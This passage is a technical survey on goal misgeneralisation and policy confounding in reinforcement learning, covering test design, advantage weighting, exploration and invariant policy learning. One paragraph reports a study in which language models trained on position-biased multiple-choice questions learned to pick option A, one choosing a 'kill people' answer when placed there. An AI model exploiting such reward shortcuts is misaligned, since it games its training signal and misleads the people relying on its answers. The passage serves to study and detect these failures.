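The random coins helped because they gave the agent levels in which running to the end was a mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyzes what can happen when such levels are rare. The paper defines a level as non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and as $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true return by more than $C$.

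A warehouse level is non-distinguishing when the lamp is over the dock. Moving the lamp to the opposite end makes the level distinguishing, but not if the only corridor to the lamp runs across the dock. In that case, a robot heading for the lamp will touch the dock on its way and earn the full reward.

Suppose all returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. Compare the best possible policy with one that follows the proxy everywhere. The two earn the same in the non-distinguishing levels. In the others, the proxy policy earns at least 0 and the best policy at most 1, so the proxy policy loses at most 1 per level. Averaged over training,

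$$V_{\text{train}}(\text{proxy}) \;\geq\; V_{\text{train}}(\text{best}) - \alpha$$

where $V_{\text{train}}$ is the average return. Real training stops short of the optimum, so suppose that it only guarantees a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, the proxy policy meets that standard. This is the core of the first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The rest concerns deployment. If a share $\beta$ of the levels there is distinguishing, some policy that passes as near-optimal in training will follow the proxy and fall short of the best return by more than $\beta C$.

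If the lamp is in the wrong place in 1 per cent of training warehouses, a robot that fails completely in those and succeeds in all the others averages 0.99, while a perfect robot averages 1. Training that allows an error of 0.01 may produce either robot. If the lamp is in the wrong place in half of the warehouses where the company then uses the first robot, that robot's average falls to 0.5.

Exceeding the threshold doesn't guarantee safety. The proxy policy's training loss is $\alpha$ times its average loss in the distinguishing levels. If going to the lamp first adds a loss of only 0.2 in each of these levels, because the robot eventually finds the dock, then the training loss is just 0.01 even when 5 per cent of training levels are distinguishing.

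The theorem shows that an undesirable policy can pass as near-optimal, but whether training produces it also depends on what the network learns easily. If no training level distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, pursuing the proxy loses no reward, so better optimisation can't remove it. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, a procedure that doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training.

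Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents on three small grid games with different shares of distinguishing levels. In two of the games, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels led to goal misgeneralisation until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent it, and much longer training made the agents slightly more robust, as expected if it reduced $\varepsilon$. The 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe general rule. Designers can add distinguishing levels, or change the objective so that rare failures count for more, as minimax-regret training does. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might also help, but they did not test this.

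### How to run the test

The test begins with a list of everything that accompanies reward in training. For the warehouse robot, this might include the lamp, the end of the hall, markings on the floor and the time since the episode began. Intermediate steps, such as collecting keys, also belong on the list. Features from earlier rounds of training belong there too, because Brown and Young found that agents trained on one target and then another kept some preference for the first target's features.

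A language model may help list the possible proxies. Nait El Barj and Sautory gave GPT-4 a description of the cheese maze and examples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the training might fail to generalise. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. This was an easy case, though, because the game was simple, it had one obvious confound, and they prompted GPT-4 for exactly this kind of failure.

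The tester then separates one feature at a time from the reward and leaves everything else unchanged. If the lamp, the floor markings and the camera angle all change together, a failure can't be traced to any one of them. The tester also checks that the agent can see the moved object in the images it receives, and that its route to one object does not force it through another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed dead ends from their maze to avoid forcing the agent through one object to reach another.

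Competence and goal attainment need separate measurements. For the robot, competence could mean few collisions and a direct route to wherever it stops, and goal attainment the share of episodes in which it reaches the dock. The tester should also record how often it reaches the lamp. With the lamp and dock apart, the main patterns are these:

| Movement | Reaches the dock | Reaches the lamp | Likely explanation |
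|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, few collisions | Usually | Only by accident | No sign that the lamp is a proxy |
| Direct, few collisions | Only by accident | Usually | Goal misgeneralisation towards the lamp |
| Direct, few collisions | Only by accident | Only by accident | A proxy that is not on the list, or not yet separated |
| Erratic | Rarely | Rarely | Loss of competence |

To measure how often an agent reaches the second object by accident, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made that object invisible and counted how often the agent stepped on it, which was about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore treated 80 per cent as a full preference for the other object. They measured competence by average episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An invisible object is a better baseline than a blind script like the one in CoinRun, because the same trained policy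 produces both figures, so differences in skill can't explain the gap between them.

The same approach works for language models. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with the correct answer always at option A. They used reinforcement learning to train several models on these questions and others on the same questions with the options shuffled. They tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled options. After shuffled training, the small Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 67 per cent and chose A about a third of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it scored about 26 per cent and chose A 99 per cent of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly did not learn the shortcut of choosing A.

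A score of 26 per cent is close to guessing, so it could mean that the model had lost its mathematical ability. To check, Mishra and colleagues examined the written reasoning as well as the chosen letter. In the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, a check of the final number found correct reasoning followed by a wrong choice in 19 per cent of answers, while a second language model used as a judge found it in 66 per cent. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, but after shuffled training the same checks gave only 0 and 6 per cent, so the model had evidently kept at least some of its ability.

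Swapping the options also separated the effect of position from that of content. One question asked whether to earn money by killing people or through honest work. The affected Qwen2.5-1.5B model chose killing in 84 per cent of 50 attempts when it was option A, and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled mathematics questions reduced the 84 per cent rate only to 70 per cent. Testers should therefore repeat the test after any repair, using material unlike the repair data.

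A company only needs to test the policy it will deploy, but a claim about a training method requires testing policies trained with many random seeds, because unusual outcomes can be rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Several proxies can fit the same behaviour

A failed test shows that the policy is not reliably pursuing the intended goal, but it may not identify the proxy. In ordinary CoinRun levels, "move right" and "go to the end wall" lead to the same behaviour, so telling them apart required a permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could also explain what they saw, but they only needed one plausible proxy to exist.

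Even a well-supported explanation can be incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one colour channel. If the choice of channel fully explained the agents' behaviour, they should all have generalised alike. Instead, they split roughly evenly when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why.

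More extensive tests can measure a policy's preferences in detail. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, if any. They used part of the data to give every object a score for each agent. In about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' choices were fairly consistent even in situations they hadn't been trained on. But the scores summarise choices between isolated objects in small mazes, and don't show what the network computes or how it would act in a quite different environment.

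Passing the test is similarly limited evidence, because the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe in training can also occur in testing. Two goals that call for the same behaviour in every test level will produce the same scores. A robot that finds the dock wherever the lamp hangs may still be following the hum of the transformer or a mark on the floor that was left in place. Rearranging objects before an episode starts can also miss correlations that the robot creates through its own choice of route.

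## Checking for correlations the agent's own behaviour creates

In the first warehouse, the lamp and the dock were correlated because an electrician had hung the lamp above the dock. A policy can also create such a correlation through its own behaviour. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) imagine an office robot that learns to fetch coffee and make photocopies. A direct corridor is the quickest way to the coffee machine, so the trained robot enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When something blocks the corridor, the robot goes to fetch coffee through the printer room but comes back with copies.

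Early in training, when the office robot was still wandering about, it passed through the printer room on both kinds of errand. Its own routine then made the room a reliable sign of a copying job, so it no longer needed the order. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The policy influences both what the agent observes now and what it observes later, which can link observations to reward in ways that another policy would not. The robot's own behaviour created the misleading cue, whereas the designers of the goal misgeneralisation experiments placed the coin or the cheese. Suau and colleagues use the term out-of-trajectory generalisation for coping with unfamiliar routes through the same environment.

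### The Frozen T-Maze

The main example is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal on the right. The agent starts on the left and receives a green or purple signal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for every step. The agent sees its location throughout but the signal only at the start, so its network receives a stack of past observations that includes the signal.

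Early in training, the agent may reach any cell after either signal, so it can choose correctly only by using the signal. It then learns the shortest routes, taking the upper path after green and the lower path after purple. From then on, every visit to the upper path follows a green signal, so the agent needs the signal only for its first move and can pick the goal from its location afterwards. Further training consists almost entirely of these two routes, and the network gradually stops using the signal after the first move.

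Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and regularly ran them in a second version of the maze, where a patch of ice makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that still used the signal would cross back. Averaged over ten seeds, return in the icy maze at first rose with return in the ordinary maze, but fell once the agents had committed to their routes.

To check whether the network had stopped using the signal, they gave the policy the same stack of observations twice, switching only the signal's colour, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the switch had a strong effect in the top right cell, near the goals. After 100,000 steps, it affected the probabilities only at the start.

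Ice technically changes the transition dynamics, but Suau and colleagues treat this as a test within one environment because every route the ice forces on the agent was possible without it.

### Valid everywhere, or only on the usual routes

A state representation $\Phi$ keeps some of the observed variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the dropped variables never matter, meaning that when two states look the same under $\Phi$, each action has the same consequences in both:

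$$\Phi(s)=\Phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(s,a)=R(s',a) \;\text{ and }\; P(\Phi(s_{\text{next}})\mid s,a)=P(\Phi(s_{\text{next}})\mid s',a)$$

This condition has to hold for all states and actions. A representation is $\pi$-Markov if the condition holds for the states that the policy $\pi$ visits and the actions that $\pi$ takes there.

In the maze, the smallest Markov representation consists of the signal and the location. Under the optimal policy, location alone is $\pi$-Markov from the first move onwards. An observer who sees the optimal agent at the green goal can be sure that the reward is 1, but an experimenter who puts the agent there will get 1 or −1, depending on the signal. Suau and colleagues define a representation as confounded by the policy when observing and intervening give different results in this way. They prove that any $\pi$-Markov representation that uses only part of the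 smallest Markov representation is confounded.

Unlike the lamp, which was a spurious feature, location in the maze is a causal one, because the reward depends on which goal the agent reaches. The agent's mistake is that it ignores a second cause. A filter that removed only spurious features would therefore keep location and would not correct the habit.

Policy confounding can also lead an agent to rely on otherwise useless features. If an agent always takes the same steps from the same starting point, it can work out where it is from the elapsed time and choose its actions using that alone. This stops working if something delays the agent.

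### Which agents formed the habit

Suau and colleagues trained agents in two more grids.

| Environment | What the agent can stop using | Why this works on its usual route | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The signal | Each signal leads to its own path | Ice pushes it onto the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key | It reaches the door's end of the corridor only after fetching the key | It starts near the door without the key |
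| Diversion | Which row it is in | It never leaves the top row | A barrier forces it into the bottom row |

In Diversion, the agent sees its full position at every step, so hidden information isn't necessary for the problem to arise.

PPO failed in the altered version of all three. DQN, which learns from stored experience, did well in both versions when it kept its last 100,000 steps, which still included the varied routes of early training. When it kept only 10,000 steps, its return in the altered versions also fell.

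Random actions helped in the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion but not in Key2Door. In the Frozen T-Maze, DQN with the small replay buffer recovered when it continued to act at random 10 per cent of the time, and PPO still performed well when random actions replaced 20 per cent of its own. A later version of Key2Door suggests why noise didn't help there. An agent that takes the best action 90 per cent of the time stands beside the door without the key in at most about one visit in a thousand, so it rarely encounters the one situation that would correct its habit.

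### Weighting actions by their advantage

The simplest policy-gradient methods weight each sampled action's update by $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Many methods use the advantage instead:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the policy's expected return from that state, averaged over its actions. Subtracting it makes individual updates less noisy without changing their average. In the 2025 follow-up, *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that this subtraction also counteracts policy confounding.

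Suppose that the estimate of $V$ uses a representation $\Phi$ that drops some variables, while $Q$ comes from returns that the agent actually received. Suau proves that

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = \big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

where $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is how often this state and action occur among all the pairs that look alike under $\Phi$, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of the other pairs. The result follows from the fact that $V$ averages over every pair, including this one. Subtracting $V$ therefore cancels part of the pair's own value, and the commoner the pair, the more it cancels.

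In the later version of Key2Door, the agent can see whether it holds the key, and opening the door with the key earns 1. Suppose that $\Phi$ keeps only the agent's location. These are the weights on moving right in the cell beside the door:

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of holding the key there | $Q$ with key | $Q$ without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
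| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, moving right with the key makes up 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416 of what happens in that cell, and the other pairs have an average value of 0.477. The formula therefore gives (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.584 × 0.523, or 0.305.

With $Q$ as the weight, each success reinforces "move right" at full weight, even once the policy has settled. Moving right without the key gets zero weight, so those samples don't discourage it. With the advantage, the weight on a routine success shrinks over training, and moving right without the key gets a large negative weight. That mistake also becomes very rare, so late in training the main benefit may be that thousands of routine samples no longer push the network much further.

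The theorem describes the size of updates. It does not prove that training will find the causes of reward, and Suau does not claim that it does. The theorem also fails in this form if the estimate of $Q$ comes entirely from a network that drops the same variables.

Suau then trained agents in the three grids, with ten seeds each. PPO did well in both the ordinary and the altered versions when it used advantages, and poorly in the altered versions when it used $Q$-values. REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, gave similar results.

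The PPO agents in the earlier study also used advantages, but they failed. Suau attributes this to normalisation, a common extra step that subtracts the batch average from each advantage and divides the result by the batch's standard deviation. Once a policy has settled, most advantages are tiny, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes them large again. PPO handled the altered version of Key2Door without normalisation but failed with it.

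Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion about normalisation when training a language model on mathematics problems. Removing normalisation left the training reward about the same and improved scores on held-out competition problems. They blame amplified noise and did not test for policy confounding, so their result supports Suau's explanation only indirectly.

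Training on advantages may also have helped by keeping the agent's paths varied. In the Frozen T-Maze, several paths to each goal are equally short. Agents trained on $Q$-values settled on one path per signal, while agents trained on advantages continued to use a mixture. If an agent passes through the same cells under both signals, its location doesn't reveal the signal, so there is no correlation to exploit. The experiments do not separate this effect from that of reweighting the samples. They also used only three simple grids, designed to expose the problem, and Suau draws no conclusion about larger ones.

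### Exploration as a source of causal information

Varied routes are useful because they are the agent's only way to test competing explanations of reward. In the T-Maze, for example, the agent might be rewarded for reaching either goal, or only for reaching the goal that matches the signal. An agent that always goes to the matching goal will collect data that fit both explanations equally well, however long it trains. One visit to the goal that doesn't match would show which is correct. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two environments differ only in what the second of two actions does, so a policy that always takes the first action gets identical data from both.

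*Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration* (Lyle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an early workshop paper on this problem, found that many algorithms mistake spurious correlations for causes when they explore too little, including some mathematically guaranteed to learn near-optimal behaviour efficiently. As with the lamp, an agent can earn near-optimal return in training while relying on a shortcut. The paper proposed an exploration strategy that tests causal hypotheses by acting on them. In imitation learning, by contrast, the data come from someone else, so a learner may conclude from an expert's driving that it should brake when the dashboard's brake light is on, as *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes.

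*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) shows that exploration can remove a spurious correlation. In its example, an agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and must reach the centre. Each of the four starting points has its own background colour, so on the best routes colour perfectly predicts the right action. PPO solved the task from all four starting points but failed when the background was a new colour. If the agent also visits the other arms under each colour, every colour occurs with every action and the correlation disappears.

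But more exploration is not always better. An agent that constantly explores learns inaccurate values for states it rarely visits, and fitting those values can create new spurious correlations. To avoid this, Weltevrede and colleagues start each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps, discard those steps, and train on what the agent does next. In a grid of four rooms, this improved DQN's performance on unfamiliar layouts more than continuous exploration did, even though continuous exploration covered more of the grid. The method also improved PPO's performance.

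Too little exploration can harm performance even without a misleading cue. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents on a 5 by 5 grid from one corner and tested them from another. The agents stored a separate value for each cell and action, so they had no learned representation that could omit a variable. Over 100 runs, agents that explored by occasional random actions did worst from the new corner and varied most between runs. Agents that favoured rarely tried actions found the best route reliably. Better exploration reduced variance here simply because the agents had learned about more of the grid.

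### Forcing the agent off its usual paths

The ice and the barrier each test a weakness that the designers already suspected. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) offer a test that doesn't depend on suspecting one. They trained 160 agents to control four simulated walking robots, using ten seeds for each algorithm and robot. They then took mid-stride states from each agent's best runs and had the other agents take over. The environment was unchanged, and the first agent's success showed that these states were manageable.

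On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed 3.9 per cent of the time in their own runs and 81.6 per cent of the time when they took over from other PPO agents. For SAC, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour, the figures were 0.9 and 38.0 per cent. On a four-legged robot, which is much harder to topple, PPO failed in 3.5 per cent of takeovers.

Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The failures could also come from a lack of skill, because each agent held the robot in its own posture and had rarely encountered the other agents' postures. The T-Maze agent, by comparison, moves competently to the wrong goal. Switching one observed feature at a time, as with the signal's colour, can help distinguish policy confounding from a lack of skill.

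For the warehouse robot, a tester could record its usual routes, choose places that another competent policy reaches but the robot seldom visits, and start it there. A policy with memory needs a different test, because an agent started in the middle of the T-Maze has never seen the signal and can only guess, so its failure would be uninformative. The tester should let such an agent begin normally, override its actions for a few steps, and then hand back control.

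The tester should then measure regret from the point of handover, using a competent policy as the reference. High regret is a reason to broaden the training. Lan and colleagues started some of SAC's training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier and now rated poorly. Its failure rate on the humanoid task when taking over from other SAC agents dropped from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent, with no loss of ordinary return.

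The test is worth repeating during training, because the agents in the T-Maze formed the habit after they had learned the task. If the return off the usual paths peaks and then falls while the ordinary return stays level, an earlier saved copy of the policy may be better to deploy.

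## Working out when a causal policy should have steadier returns

Once a test has exposed a shortcut, an engineer may want to retrain the policy to ignore the misleading feature. Whether this makes returns steadier depends on what the policy can observe, which causal links differ between environments, and whether those environments are equally difficult. In simple cases, the engineer can work this out on paper before retraining.

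*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) works this out for contextual bandits, which are tasks with a single decision per episode. For example, a doctor sees some facts about a new patient, picks a dose and observes the outcome, and the choice has no effect on the next patient. With only one step, the return is the reward. The one-step setting leaves out long-term consequences and the correlations a policy creates through the states it visits, but it makes exact results possible.

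### A bandit with several environments

The model has four equations, where $e$ stands for the environment:

$$U := s_e(X, U, \varepsilon_U)$$
$$X := h_e(X, U, \varepsilon_X)$$
$$A := g_\pi(X, \varepsilon_A)$$
$$R := f(X, U, A, \varepsilon_R)$$

$X$ is the list of features the policy observes, $U$ the list of hidden variables, $A$ the action, $R$ the reward, and each $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Variables within $X$ and $U$ may depend on one another, but never in a loop. The subscript $e$ in the first two equations means the environment can change how the hidden variables and the features arise. The reward equation has no subscript $e$, so the reward mechanism is the same in every environment.

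Even so, the relation between the observed features and the reward can differ between environments. This happens when a hidden variable affects both the reward and a feature, which is known as confounding. The feature then predicts the reward through the hidden variable, and a new environment can change how well it does so. The main example of Saengkyongam and colleagues, with simple numbers filled in, is:

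$$X_1 := gU + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 := a + \varepsilon_2$$
$$R := \begin{cases} X_2 + U + \varepsilon_R & \text{for action } 0 \\ -X_2 - U + \varepsilon_R & \text{for action } 1 \end{cases}$$

$U$ and all the noise terms are standard normal, and the environment sets $g$ and $a$. The right choice is action 0 when $X_2 + U$ is positive and action 1 when it is negative. The policy does not observe $U$, but it does observe $X_1$, which gives some information about $U$ unless $g$ is zero.

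The core of the causal graph is $X_1 \leftarrow U \rightarrow R \leftarrow X_2$. Arrows also run from the environment to both features, from both features to the action, and from the action to the reward.

### Which features are invariant

$X_2$ is invariant as long as the policy uses no other feature. For example, when $X_2 = 2$, action 0 has an expected reward of 2 in every environment. Changing $a$ can make high values of $X_2$ more or less common, but it does not change the expected reward of each action at a given value of $X_2$.

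No set that contains $X_1$ is invariant. If $X_1 = 2$, the best estimate of $U$ is 1 when $g = 1$, 0 when $g = 0$, and −1 when $g = -1$, so the same value of $X_1$ favours different actions in different environments. Adding $X_2$ does not change this.

An invariant set can still include a feature that does not cause the reward, such as the hum of the dock's transformer. In a larger example, Saengkyongam and colleagues keep a third feature that the hidden variable influences but the environment does not alter directly.

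When nobody knows the graph, the invariant sets have to be found from data with environment labels. If an earlier policy chose its actions using $X_1$, even $X_2$ can look unstable in that data, because the environment affected $X_1$, which affected the action, which affected the reward. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the data to imitate a policy that used only the candidate features. They then predict the reward from those features and test whether the prediction errors have the same average in every environment. They repeat this for every subset of features, train a policy on each subset that passes, and keep the policy with the highest estimated reward. Ten features give 1,024 subsets, and a camera image has far too many pixels to test every subset. For images, researchers instead train deep networks with penalties that encourage invariant internal features.

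### Returns of the two policies

Suppose the designers train two policies with $a = 0$ and $g = 1$. The policy that uses both features learns that the best estimate of $U$ is $X_1/2$, so it chooses action 0 whenever $X_2 + X_1/2$ is positive. The causal policy uses only $X_2$, so it chooses action 0 whenever $X_2$ is positive.

Call the quantity whose sign decides the action $Z$, and let $W = X_2 + U$ be the expected reward of action 0. Both are normal with mean zero as long as $a = 0$, and a standard formula then gives the average return:

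$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Z,W)}{\mathrm{sd}(Z)}$$

For the policy with both features, the covariance is $1 + g/2$ and the variance of $Z$ is $1 + (g^2+1)/4$. At $g = 1$, the return is 0.798 × 1.5 / 1.225, or 0.98. At $g = -1$, the variance is the same but the covariance falls to 0.5, and the return falls to 0.33. For the causal policy, the covariance and the variance are both 1 for any $g$, so the return stays at 0.80.

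| Environment ($a = 0$) | Policy using both features | Policy using only $X_2$ | Best policy for someone who knows $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 1$, as in training | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| $g = 0$ | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| $g = -1$ | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

If the three environments are equally common, the causal policy has a higher mean (0.80 against 0.67), a better worst case (0.80 against 0.33) and a lower variance across conditions (zero against 0.07). At $g = -3$, the policy with both features would average −0.21, which is worse than always choosing the same action.

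The policy with both features can have the higher mean return if most held-out environments resemble training. Suppose that three in four have $g = 1$ and the fourth has $g = -1$. The policy with both features then has a mean of 0.81, against 0.80 for the causal policy, although its variance and worst case are still much worse. The causal policy's return is 0.18 lower in each familiar environment and 0.47 higher in the unfamiliar one, so the two means are equal when about 72 per cent of environments are familiar. If $g$ stays above 0.25 everywhere, the policy with both features has the higher return in every environment, so removing $X_1$ is a mistake.

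Now suppose that $a$ changes from 0 to 2. The causal policy's return rises from 0.80 to about 2.02, because $X_2$ is now usually well above zero, which makes the right action both easier to identify and more rewarding. The relation between $X_2$ and the reward has not changed, so a stable mechanism does not imply stable returns.

The causal policy's returns can even vary more than those of the policy that uses both features. With $g = 1$ throughout, the policy that uses both features earns 0.98 at $a = 0$ and 2.05 at $a = 2$. Its variance across these two environments is 0.29, and the causal policy's is 0.37. Researchers who varied only $a$ would conclude that causal structure had increased the variance, while those who varied only $g$ would conclude that it had reduced it. Regret differs much less between the two environments with $g = 1$. It is 0.18 at $a = 0$ and 0.04 at $a = 2$ for the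 causal policy, and zero in both for the other policy.

### What the worst-case theorem guarantees

Saengkyongam and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward in the environment where it does worst:

$$V(\pi) = \inf_{e} \mathbb{E}^{\pi,e}[R]$$

Their main theorem gives conditions under which the best invariant policy has the highest worst-case performance of all policies, including those that use every feature. At least one invariant set must exist, and every hidden variable must affect the reward directly. The most demanding condition is that, for each environment in the range considered, there must be another with the same distribution of observed features but no confounding, meaning that the hidden variables no longer influence the unstable features.

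In the worked example, the environment with $g = 0$ does this. $X_1$ is pure noise there, so no policy can average more than 0.80 when $a = 0$. A policy's worst case cannot be higher than its return in that environment, which means that no policy can have a worst case above 0.80. The causal policy earns 0.80 in all three environments, so nothing can beat it. (Strictly, the matching environment should also leave the spread of $X_1$ unchanged, but this makes no difference to the argument.)

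The conclusion can fail if the environments never remove the confounding, for example when $g$ always stays above 0.25. The condition is an assumption about where the policy will operate, and training data cannot confirm it. A company that knows its warehouses will stay much like the first may reasonably reject the assumption.

A weaker guarantee holds without this condition. In every environment, the best invariant policy earns at least as much as the best policy that ignores the features and always takes the same action. That minimum can be low. At $a = 2$, always choosing action 0 earns 2.00, and the causal policy earns 2.02.

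Learning an invariant policy from data also requires assuming that any set of features that is invariant across the training environments is invariant elsewhere. This assumption fails with a single training environment, because $X_1$ also counts as invariant there. Neither guarantee concerns variance, so a policy with the best possible worst-case return may still have much higher returns in some environments than in others.

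### When ordinary training is enough

The same paper also shows that if the observed features account for all of the environment's influence on the reward, designers can pool the data from every training environment and maximise average reward in the usual way. With enough data, the resulting policy has the best worst-case performance. Training does not need environment labels, a causal graph or a penalty.

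Suppose a new sensor measures $U$. A policy trained only at $g = 1$ would learn to choose using the sign of $X_2 + U$ and would give $X_1$ no weight, because $X_1$ adds nothing once $U$ is known. With $a = 0$, its return would be 1.13 for any value of $g$. The causal policy's return is 0.80, so measuring the hidden variable $U$ gives a higher return than discarding its proxy, $X_1$.

The result assumes that every combination of feature values can occur in every environment. This is not true of the first warehouse, where the lamp never moves away from the dock. The robot therefore does not contradict the result, even though it followed the lamp when its camera also showed the dock. The worst-case theorem for invariant policies makes the same assumption, so it does not cover this case either.

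Training with the lamp in other places can supply the missing combinations, but a hidden variable is a different problem. If shelves block the camera's view of the dock, the lamp is a useful clue in warehouses where electricians hang it above the dock, but misleads the robot elsewhere. More data from the first warehouse would only strengthen the robot's reliance on the lamp.

Pooling varied data can help even with hidden variables. If half of the training data in the worked example came from $g = 1$ and half from $g = -1$, the two opposite relations would cancel and ordinary training would ignore $X_1$. If three quarters came from $g = 1$ and a quarter from $g = -1$, training would give $X_1$ half its former weight. The resulting policy earns 0.94 and 0.56 in the two environments. If deployment has the same mixture, its mean is 0.85, which is higher than that of either earlier policy. The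 causal policy still has the better worst case, but by a smaller margin than it has over a policy trained at $g = 1$ alone.

### Simulated bandits and warfarin doses

Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the theory on simulated bandits with the same graph as the worked example but three actions. They trained two policies on 10,000 observations, first from two environments and then from six, and measured each policy's regret in many new environments. The policy based on $X_2$ had the smaller worst-case regret. Its advantage was largest in environments far from those in training, as expected from the worked example.

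In that comparison, they told the method which feature was invariant. In another, they tested whether the method could find that feature on its own, using between 1,000 and 81,000 observations and 500 repetitions at each size. The test usually accepted $X_2$, and it accepted wrong sets less often as the number of observations grew. For a fixed number of observations, it rejected wrong sets more often when the data came from more environments. Wrongly accepting an unstable feature is therefore a real risk when data are scarce or come from few environments.

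The study with real patients concerned warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely from person to person. The records covered about 5,700 patients from 21 research groups on four continents. The policy chose a low, medium or high dose, and the reward depended on how far the choice was from the patient's known optimal dose. Since the records did not name the continent, Saengkyongam and colleagues sorted the research groups into four clusters by the racial composition of their patients and used these as environments. They kept the ten most predictive features, then trained on three clusters and tested on the fourth, holding out each cluster in turn.

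On the original data, the causal method's invariant policy did about as well as ordinary policies in all four tests. The pooling result would lead us to expect this if the ten features, two of which were genetic, captured most of the differences between the clusters. The clusters may also have been too similar for the choice of method to matter.

Saengkyongam and colleagues then created the kind of problem the method is meant to solve. They hid the two genetic features and added an artificial feature that depended on them more strongly in some clusters than in others. This time the invariant policy beat the ordinary policies in most of the four tests. It also nearly matched a version set to exclude the artificial feature, except when the third cluster was held out. There, the invariance test failed to reject the artificial feature, possibly because the feature's relation to the reward varied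 too little across the three training clusters.

In the warfarin study, the method thus showed a benefit only after the researchers built in a hidden variable and an unstable proxy for it. This is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but little evidence of how often they hold in medicine. The theory also hasn't been fully extended to tasks with many steps, where Saengkyongam and colleagues consider the role of invariance not yet fully understood.

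### When only the effect of an action is stable

Requiring the whole relation between features and reward to stay the same is often too strict. One hospital may have better outcomes than another whatever the doctors prescribe, while a drug helps a given patient equally in both, and only that benefit matters for choosing the treatment.

Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, build on this point. For an action 1 (treat) and an action 0 (do not treat), the effect of treatment in environment $e$ for someone with features $x$ is

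$$\tau_e(x) = \mathbb{E}_e[R \mid x, \text{treat}] - \mathbb{E}_e[R \mid x, \text{do not treat}]$$

A set of features is effect-invariant if this difference is the same function of $x$ in every environment. Part of the expected reward may still vary with the environment, as long as the action does not influence that part.

In their opening example, $e$ is either 1 or −1, and

$$X := eU + \varepsilon_X, \qquad R := 2e + X + U + A(1 + X) + \varepsilon_R$$

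The environment enters the reward equation directly, so no set of features is fully invariant. But the effect of treatment is $1 + x$ in both environments, so a policy that sees only $X$ does best in both by treating whenever $X$ exceeds −1. On a simulated sample, a test rejected full invariance (p = 0.01) but did not reject effect-invariance (p = 0.64).

In each environment, this policy's average return is about 1.20 higher than that of never treating. Its average return is 3.20 where $e = 1$ and −0.80 where $e = -1$, so its variance across conditions is 4, even though it has no regret in either environment.

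The theoretical guarantees resemble the earlier ones. Under suitable assumptions, the best effect-invariant policy never does worse in a new environment than the best fixed treatment. If some possible environment makes the other features useless, this policy also has the best worst-case performance, measured by improvement over a baseline treatment rather than by total reward.

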